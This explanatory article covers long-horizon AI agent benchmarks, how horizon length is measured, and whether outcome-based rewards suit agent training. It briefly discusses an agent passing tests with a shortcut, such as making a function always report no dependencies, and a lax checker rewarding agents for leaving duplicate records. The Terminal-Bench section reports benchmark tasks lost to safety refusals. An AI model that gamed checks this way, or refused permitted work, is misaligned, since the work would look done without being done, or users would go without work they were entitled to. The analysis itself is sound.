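# Long-horizon agent benchmarks and the case for outcome-based rewards

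## Agents, episodes and rewards

A language model by itself only produces text from text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop in which the model reads the situation, takes an action with a tool, sees the result and continues. Agents now repair software, handle customer requests and operate office programs through the same screen a person would use. Their tasks have also become long. *OSWorld 2.0*, by XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), is a set of 108 computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and leading agents average more than 300 steps per task.

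A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and benchmarks of long tasks mostly grade the result. Once the agent has finished, a program checks the resulting files or database, and the steps the agent took count for little or nothing. Developers use the same sort of check to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. Because the two practices are so similar, it is easy to assume without argument that scoring long tasks at the end is a good reason to reward agents only at the end.

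### The loop

The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the tools, keeps the memory and passes each result back to the model. No model acts without one, so a test of an agent is always a test of the pair, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. (Anthropic also speaks of an evaluation harness, which is a separate program: it sets up the tasks, records what happens and runs the grading.)

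A step is one action and the response to it, which may be a screenshot, a page of text or an error message. A single click and a forty-line script each count as one step. The model writes each action one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the environment, meaning everything the agent acts on, reacts only to the complete action. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this difference in scale between tokens and actions in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

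An episode is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops or runs out of budget. The record of all its steps is the trajectory. *OpenComputer* (2026) is typical: at each step, the harness captures the screen, sends the image to the agent, executes the agent's action and logs everything. After the agent stops or hits the step limit, the harness tries to save any open work before the checks run. When the agent talks to people, it is harder to tell when an episode has ended, because a message could be a question or a goodbye. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) solves this with a separate stop signal, sent to a recipient that never replies, so that a question to the customer cannot end the episode by accident.

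### A travel claim in ten steps

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file the claim for last week's client visit to Leeds. The agent has tools for the mailbox, the company's travel policy and the claims system. At the end, five conditions must hold:

- the claim is for the right amount, £320;
- it carries the train receipt and the hotel receipt, and no others;
- it has the right cost code, 4420;
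- the approver has a notification;
- nothing else in the system has changed.

The agent gets the instruction but not this list, which the checker (a program, judge model or person) uses to grade the result. Every item on the list should still follow from what the agent can find out, since otherwise a competent agent could fail through no fault of its own.

One episode might go like this.

1. The agent searches the mailbox for receipts and finds three: train £84, hotel £236, and a restaurant bill for £41 from the weekend after the trip.
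2. It opens the travel policy, which lists code 4410 for conferences and 4420 for client visits.
3. It creates a claim. The server times out and returns an error.
4. It tries again, and claim 119 opens.
5. It enters £320 and code 4420.
6. It attaches the train and hotel receipts.
7. It lists the open claims and sees two, 119 and an empty 118. The request in step 3 had gone through after all.
8. It deletes claim 118.
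9. It submits claim 119 with a notification to the approver.
10. It writes "Your claim is filed" and stops.

All five conditions hold. If the agent had skipped steps 7 and 8, its closing message would have been identical, but the system would have contained a stray claim. The outcome is the state of the system when the episode ends, regardless of whether the agent reports success. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

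Real checkers differ on the fifth condition. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check only for the requested state, so an agent that also creates a second record still passes, as the paper acknowledges. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is stricter. It copies the database before and after the episode, computes the difference, and fails the attempt if any change is neither on the list of expected changes nor in an ignored field, such as a timestamp. Under this rule, the ten-step episode passes because claim 118 was created and deleted between the two copies, but the eight-step version fails.

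*OSWorld 2.0* includes a real task similar to this one, with a conference, a talk at Stanford and five applications. It traces one trajectory of 493 steps. The agent reads the account codes in the policy at step 9 but has no form to enter them in until around step 290. No e-mail contains the traveller's employee number, so the agent finds it in an old report at step 139. It submits at step 492 and scores 0.76 out of 1, losing points over a per-diem location and a few missing images. *CUAWright* (2026) reports a different agent on the same task, which scored 0.88 using 167 model calls and about 117 minutes. That agent wrote two small tools for work a person would have done by clicking, one to open e-mails by subject line and one to search the bank account. The number of steps therefore depends on the harness and the agent's approach as well as on the task, but the scores are comparable because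 both come from the final state.

### Rewards in symbols

Write $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, which here comprises every record in the claims system and every e-mail, opened or not. The agent sees only an observation $o_t$, a partial view of $s_t$. In the text game that *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as its illustration, the agent enters "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, while the state holds the whole map. Step 3 of the travel claim is a worse case, because afterwards the state contains claim 118 but the observation is an error message.

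The agent chooses its action $a_t$ from what it has seen and done so far, and the environment moves to a new state,

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where the $\sim$ allows for chance (servers do time out). The textbook name for this arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use it to separate agents from earlier chatbot training, where an episode was one prompt and one response. With a single step, a reward at the end and a reward for every step are the same thing. The choice between them only appears once episodes have many steps.

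Each action can bring a reward $r_t$, which is just a number. The return of an episode with $T$ steps is the sum:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

Many texts multiply rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay. Barto, in a separate text titled *Reinforcement Learning*, says this is mathematically convenient when an interaction can go on without limit. That reason doesn't apply to an episode with a step budget, and discounting can shrink late rewards in a long episode to almost nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received at step 10 is worth 0.91 at step 1, and the same reward received at step 493 is worth 0.007. Ren and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards.

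One special case matters more than the general formula:

$$r_t = 0 \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R.$$

With a terminal reward, every step's reward is zero except the last, and the return is $R$. For the travel claim, the rewards are nine zeros followed by a 1. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical of agent tasks, where a signal of success or failure comes only when the episode is over.

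The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so training is meant to increase the average return across attempts. This average is the expected return, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G]$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Outcome and process

An outcome reward depends only on the outcome. For the travel claim, the simplest version gives 1 if all five conditions hold and 0 if any fails. A more lenient version would give partial credit for four out of five. The wasted request in step 3 doesn't lower the reward, because step 8 fixed the problem it caused.

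A process reward applies to individual steps. A designer might give 0.1 for opening the policy before entering a cost code and subtract 0.1 for creating a duplicate claim. Some steps are easy to score this way, but step 4 is not, because it produced the duplicate even though retrying after an error message was sensible given the information the agent had. The *CUAWright* agent read its reimbursement claim back before submitting and noticed that the date range on the review page ran backwards. It worked out that the application was sorting dates as text, and left the data alone. This good work left no trace in the final state, so an outcome reward can credit it only as part of a successful episode.

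A single reward function can cover both task completion and progress along the way. The one Zhang and colleagues define has a term for completing the task, another for progress at a step, and is zero otherwise.

A terminal reward is defined by when it arrives and an outcome reward by what it depends on, though much of the literature uses the terms almost as synonyms. If a judge reads the whole trajectory afterwards and gives one mark for tidy work, that reward is terminal but is not an outcome reward. Rewards that mix outcome and process are also common. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with one. Ninety percent of the reward comes from comparing the changes an agent made with the changes the task required, regardless of how the agent made them. The other 10% is for well-formed tool calls and a proper ending, so it depends on the process even though it also arrives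 at the end.

The preference for rewarding results rather than methods predates language models. According to the lecture slides for the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a goal should specify the result, not the method, and must be outside the agent's direct control. Both points favour a checker that inspects the claims system and ignores the agent's own account of its work. But the slides also include the requirement that the agent be able to measure success frequently during its lifespan, and an agent that learns how it did only once every 493 steps barely meets it.

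### One number, two uses

Suppose an agent attempts the travel claim 100 times and passes 62. A benchmark reports 62% as an estimate of $J(\theta)$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. Training uses the same 100 results to change $\theta$, so that the actions in the 62 passing attempts become more likely and those in the other 38 less likely. The checker computes each result the same way whether it is used as a benchmark score or a training reward.

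That is why the same checker can be used for both testing and training. It takes the final state, sometimes with the starting state for comparison, and calculates a number in the same way whether that number is used as a score or a reward. If the checker is a program, it can also run the thousands of times that training requires without human involvement. It doesn't need a reference solution to compare steps against, so it can still grade an agent that, during training, finds a route the task's designer never thought of. In Niederman, Yang and Erdil's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, which builds training environments, says that a test case and a training environment each consist of a prompt, an environment and a grader, and differ mainly in how they are used.

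Existing tools already let the same tasks and checkers serve for both evaluation and training. The Terminal-Bench team (2025) released the second version of its benchmark of command-line tasks with Harbor, a package for both evaluating agents and improving them. In the original benchmark, shared code turned each task's test output into a pass or a fail. Under Harbor, each task's own test script writes the result to a file called reward.txt. Thinking Machines, a company that offers model training as a service, documents one command that trains a model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and another that evaluates a model on them without training. After the first command is run, the second is no longer a fair test of that model. Tasks are also expensive. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000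 per task, and they list filing an expense report among the office tasks in growing demand. At those prices, few buyers will want to pay for separate checkers for training and evaluation.

Still, the claim that these checkpoints can serve as training rewards is weaker than the claim that they should. *OSWorld 2.0* notes that its checkpoints were designed for measurement and audited by hand, not produced as training rewards. Quality may also differ. According to Yang, labs pay more per test case for evaluations than for training, where they need tasks in bulk and settle for cheaper ones. A checker's mistakes also have different effects in evaluation and training. If the checker for the travel claim overlooks stray duplicates, a benchmark overstates some agents' scores by a few points, whereas training repeatedly rewards agents for leaving the duplicates behind.

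If a task has a good final check, an end-only reward is available and probably easy to compute. To show that it is the right reward, we also need to show that individual steps are hard to reward well, that an agent can learn from a single number after hundreds of actions, that the check stays reliable once a model is trained against it, and that the conditions on the list cover what the employee wanted.

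## How the length of a task is measured

The longer a task is, the more decisions a single reward at the end has to account for. Researchers call the length of a task its horizon and measure it by the agent's steps, the tokens the model handles, or the time a skilled person would need. The same task can be long by one measure and short by another.

### Steps, tokens and hours

Steps are the natural unit for training because each one is a decision the agent could have made differently. But the number of steps can vary widely for the same work, as it did for the two agents that filed the conference claim in *OSWorld 2.0*.

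Token counts measure how much text the model processes, which drives the cost and determines how soon the context window fills up. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) reports averages of 90 tool calls, 1 million tokens and hours of running time across 32 scenarios drawn from everyday use of AI. Such a scenario has less than a third as many steps as a typical attempt at an *OSWorld 2.0* task, but it uses about 11,000 tokens per call, so a task with a modest number of steps can still involve a lot of reading. Token counts also depend on whether rereading is included. If each of 90 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the total is 90,000 when each token counts once, but about 4.1 million when the harness sends the whole record back to the model at every step and each rereading counts.

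Human working time is a familiar measure that stays the same when someone changes the harness, but it depends on who does the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues in their organisation's own code. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore count as anything from a half-hour task to a nine-hour one.

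### One long task or fifty short ones

Suppose an agent has to file one travel claim for each of 50 employees, and each claim would take a person ten minutes. That is more than eight hours of human work, but no claim depends on any other. The harness can start a new episode for each claim, and a wrong cost code in the first doesn't affect the other 49.

Suppose the agent has to prepare next year's travel budget. It picks an exchange rate in the first hour and uses it for every later figure. The budget might also take a person eight hours, but here an early mistake carries into later work, and the agent has to remember or find again what it decided earlier. The *OSWorld 2.0* claim was partly like this, since the agent read the account codes long before it could use them.

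Only the length of the budget causes problems for a single final reward. Each of the 50 claims could have its own reward, close to the work it grades.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) suspects that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project splits fairly well into separate pieces, and a project of several person-years nearly always does. Cotra compares this to a school arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. If all large projects were like that, an agent that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size by giving pieces of it to copies of itself. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project into clean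 enough pieces might itself be a two-month task.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task instead by the calendar time a large team would need to complete it. By that measure, the 50 claims would take about ten minutes, while the budget would still take much closer to eight hours. The two tasks are the same length when measured in ordinary human working time.

### From human hours to a success curve

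The best-known measure based on human working time is the time horizon, introduced by Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues needed a set of tasks, how long each one takes a human, and a record of which tasks each model could do.

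The measurement starts with 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom GPU code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

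People with relevant expertise then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR bases a task's length only on how long the successful attempts took. Models attempt each task several times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure, choosing a threshold for tasks with graded scores. It does not take into account how long the model takes.

For each model, the last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones:

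$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\,(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls each time task length doubles. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero exactly when $t = h_{50}$, where success and failure are equally likely.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so its log-odds of success are $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, a success rate of about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so its log-odds are −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Dividing by the slope puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below four hours, at about 48 minutes. This is a fifth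 of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

A four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in four hours. The invented model fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks. Length also isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

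### The series since March 2025

In the original paper, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and gave new estimates for 14 models. Some of them moved a long way:

| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) |
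|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Under version 1.1, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days under version 1.1, compared with 165 under the original suite. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Both versions show fast exponential growth, but the trend deserves a little caution because changing some of the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

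A month later, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series again on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and adds open-ended ones that call for judgement, where models remain weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

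(Both news accounts of the update describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven. Four is close to the post-2023 trend in version 1.1.)

### How far to trust the hours

The trend has held up better under criticism than the individual numbers have. The main problem is that few very long tasks have known human times. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. The suite was also running short of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That is why the 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress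 report* (2026) concluded that the suite needed much longer tasks, and the November update added some.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), treats the human times as uncertain. METR's analysis takes each one as exact, even when it is based on a few attempts or an estimate. Allowing for the uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. If all the human times are off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. A bias that grows with task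 length could affect it, for example if METR's best engineers tended to get the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which may not be true. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which analyzes 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are models and the questions are tasks.

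The resulting curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that band are about equally hard for models, even though some take people ten times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by fitting them to some families of related tasks and predicting success on the rest. The predictions were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures.

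Most of the improvement concerns older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it matters little for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimate of each model's ability without converting it back into hours, the points fell almost exactly on METR's after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading. Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, where the version 1.1 tasks stop. It could have another flat stretch there, in which case a model could jump from a one-week to a one-month horizon with only a small gain in ability.

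All of this assumes tasks like METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted the METR-style horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly. Part of the gap may also come from how task length was judged. If the companies based it on their own employees, who know the code, the same work would look shorter than it would to METR's contractors. But the largest gap between contractors and maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' data was a factor of 18, smaller than either ratio, so it seems likely that real work is also harder for models than benchmark tasks of the same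 length.

### Does every extra step multiply the risk?

People often use simple arithmetic to explain why long tasks are hard. Suppose each step goes right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. An episode of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $q^n$. At 99% reliability per step, an agent would complete the ten-step travel claim 90% of the time, but a 300-step task only 4.9% of the time. To have a 50% chance of completing 300 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.77% of the time.

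This model is flawed because a wrong step rarely ruins the whole task immediately. In the travel claim, the agent found and deleted the duplicate before submitting. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 300 steps without one is 74%, compared with 4.9% if the agent repaired nothing. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

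Steps and tasks also vary in difficulty. An agent can almost always open a mailbox, but it is much less likely to notice a duplicate claim that triggers no error message. Suppose that in half of all 300-step tasks each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and in the other half 98.1%. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent now passes 74% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones. That is 37% overall, more than seven times what the simple model predicts.

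Real data allow a rough test. If the risk of failure were constant for every minute of human work, success would fall as $2^{-t/h_{50}}$. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the constant-risk curve and the logistic curve from earlier give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant risk | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% |

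If a model's failure rate were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured about a fifth. Models therefore fail more of the short tasks and pass more of the long ones than they would at a constant failure rate. We would expect this if some tasks suit a model better than others of the same length.

Nguyen and Fithian's data support the same conclusion. They looked at sets of runs in which the same model attempted the same task repeatedly. If each run succeeded independently with the probability that METR's curve gives for a task of that length, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Whether a model fails a long task seems to depend more on whether it can do that particular task at all than on a chance error along the way.

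### The same work, alone and inside a project

None of these figures isolates the effect of length, because longer tasks usually differ in other ways too. The cleanest way to measure that effect is to give an agent the same piece of work twice, once on its own and once in the middle of a larger task. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) includes such a comparison.

The benchmark has 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. Agents carry them out in a simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep their state between actions, and an environment for running code. Each project consists of several subtasks, and a later one may depend on a decision, a computed value or a file from an earlier one. A project can take thousands of steps. Checkers compare the final state of the applications and the files the agent produced against an average of 195 criteria per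 project.

The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a whole project.

The zero completion rate is weaker evidence than it looks that long projects make agents perform worse. If an agent completes 38.5% of subtasks, and each succeeds or fails independently, it would finish a project with only five subtasks less than 1% of the time. Across 32 projects, it would most likely finish none, even if working on a long project did not make it worse. Chua's direct comparison is more informative. Agents did substantially better on a selection of the subtasks in isolation than on the same subtasks inside complete projects, with identical scoring criteria.

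There are at least two possible reasons. A subtask may inherit a wrong figure from an earlier stage of the project, in which case the agent could do its part perfectly and still fail. Or the agent may work less well after thousands of steps, when it has a long record to search and more to keep track of. Better checking early on would help with inherited errors, and better memory would help with the long record. In either case, testing the parts separately overestimates how well the agent would do on the whole project. If Chua had used the results for training and rewarded only finished projects, every episode would have earned zero.

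## Benchmarks of software and research work

Chua needed an average of 195 criteria to grade each everyday project. Programmers already write similar criteria for their own use in the form of software tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. The best-known agent benchmarks grew out of such tests. Later benchmarks applied the idea to research, where the right answer is harder to write down.

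### A one-line bug in Astropy

Most of these benchmarks follow the design of *SWE-bench* (2023), which consists of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code. Each problem comes from an issue, in which a user reported a bug or asked for a feature, and the changes the project accepted to resolve it. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (the project's complete code) from just before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

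One of the problems comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy lets users join small mathematical models into larger ones, and one of its functions reports which outputs of the combined model depend on which inputs. A user noticed that the function gave the right answer when he or she added two straight-line models to a larger model one at a time. If the user joined the two lines to each other first, the function wrongly reported that each line's output depended on the other's input.

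An agent would typically search for the function, write a few lines that reproduce the user's example, and trace the wrong values back to their source. The cause is a helper function that fills part of a table with ones instead of copying the values already computed for the inner model, and the developers fixed it by changing one line.

The agent can run anything while it works, including the project's existing tests, but only its changes to the code, called the patch, are graded. The grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, adds the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, which the agent has not seen, and runs all the tests. Two tests that failed before the fix must now pass, and 13 tests that already passed must keep passing.

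Write $F$ for the tests that must change from failing to passing, $P$ for those that must keep passing, and $x_i$ for the result of test $i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

$$R = \prod_{i \in F \cup P} x_i.$$

One failed test makes the product zero, so a patch that passes 14 of the 15 tests gets the same score as an empty patch.

The benchmark groups each project's tests automatically, based on their results with and without the developers' real fix. It includes a problem only if the fix makes at least one test go from failing to passing.

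The 13 older tests serve roughly the same purpose as the fifth condition on the travel claim, which is that nothing else has changed. An agent could eliminate the behavior the user complained about by making the function always report no dependencies. Some of the older tests would then fail, because they use models whose parts do depend on each other. But these tests only catch damage to behavior that somebody thought to test, whereas comparing two copies of the database catches any change.

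### Harder versions

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It received the issue and some files that a search program had picked out, then wrote its patch in one go without running anything, so it was not working as an agent.

Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists overly specific tests, vague issues and environments that were hard to set up. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, a set of 500 problems that human developers had checked, though it later proved to have faults too. The tasks in this standard test of coding agents are not very long. The developers estimated that about nine in ten fixes would take under an hour, and episodes average 15 turns according to a comparison in *AgencyBench*, whose own scenarios average 90.

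GPT-5.2 solved 80% of SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. According to R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5% by June 2026. At 95%, only 25 problems remain unsolved, too few to compare two strong models reliably.

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025, uses the same kind of tests on larger problems. It has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, and the developers' own fixes average about 107 lines across four files. Some of the code belongs to startups that have never published it, so models are much less likely to have seen the answers in training. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3%. By June 2026, R&D World was reporting scores of 80.0% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5.

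These figures don't all come from the same experiment. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Anthropic averaged its own models' scores over five trials but took its competitors' scores from their published reports. The choice of harness can easily change a score by a few points, so a two-point gap between two companies' models probably isn't meaningful, although a 20-point gap is.

By the autumn of 2026, neither version of SWE-bench appeared in Anthropic's or OpenAI's main results tables. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for its November model, reports coding results on FrontierSWE v2 and FrontierCode 2.0. The model scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. It scores only 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses DeepSWE v1.1,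 on which all six models in the table score between 67% and 75%.

### Testing a whole machine

SWE-bench grades only the agent's patch. Terminal-Bench tests the final state of the machine the agent worked on, so the agent's output can be an edited file, a trained model or a running service.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gives partial credit on longer tasks, uses an existing task format. Each task consists of an instruction in plain language, a Docker image, a configuration file and a reference solution. The image is a template for a container, a sealed-off system with its own files and programs. The agent works inside the container by typing commands, and it can install software, edit any file and start programs.

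For example, in one task the agent must set up a server that lets the user upload a web page with Git, the standard tool for sharing code, and then open the page in a browser. The agent can do this in many ways, and the grader doesn't check which one it used. The grader uploads a page, requests it over the web and compares the text. An agent that configures everything correctly but forgets to start the web server fails, and that mistake wouldn't appear in a patch.

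Tasks in terminal and coding benchmarks mostly take between a few minutes and an hour, according to Li and colleagues. The June 2026 models had similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World lists 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5, 83.4% for GPT-5.5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 comes from safety refusals rather than a difference in ability. Digital Applied, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts a refusal passed the task to the older Opus 4.8 partway through. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the outside tester Vals AI, gives the next version a score of 85.02% when other Claude models could take over after a refusal and 79.03% when those cases counted as failures. There were 23 such cases in 267, and the six-point drop implies that about 16 of them had passed. Both scores are legitimate, but the higher one includes work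 by other models, so only the lower one measures what Fable 5.1 finishes alone.

Newer versions have brought the scores back down. Claude Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The table in OpenAI's September announcement covers version 4.0 and a separate set of scientific tasks:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
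| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 22.4% |

Opus 5 scores higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on 3.0, so the newer version may not be harder, though a different harness or setting could also explain the difference. How some models compare depends heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash is within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, but scores 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a third of Astra's score.

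Scores on the scientific set are rising fastest. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% in Anthropic's November table. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it in the lead. OpenAI said it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The new model's score depends on the baseline, because OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% and Anthropic's lists it at 68.1%. Only the second baseline would put the new model above Fable 5.2, at about 77%. Either way, the best score has more than tripled since June's Fable 5.

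### When the product is research

Tests are harder to write for research, because two good reproductions of the same experiment may share no code and get slightly different numbers. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a detailed marking scheme instead. The agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write code that reproduces the paper's main contributions without looking at the original code.

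*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge model grades an agent's reproduction of a paper by comparing the agent's code with a rubric tree. The reproduced paper's authors contributed to the tree, which splits the task into smaller and smaller parts until each is a requirement that the judge can mark as met or not. The score is a weighted average. Suppose the method carries two thirds of the weight and the experiments one third. An agent that meets three of four equally weighted requirements for the method, and none for the experiments, scores $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.75 = 0.5$, whereas it would score zero under the SWE-bench rule.

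A complete attempt can take around 12 hours. PaperBench and MLE-bench episodes last about ten times as long and take about ten times as many turns as those in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents also tend to stop too soon. Liu and colleagues started with a model that averaged 115 turns and scored 38.6%. After they trained it on recordings of long attempts by a stronger model, it averaged 733 turns and scored 55.9%. The recordings presumably taught it more than persistence, so the extra turns may not account for all of the gain. The researchers also changed the harness to keep agents from ending the task early.

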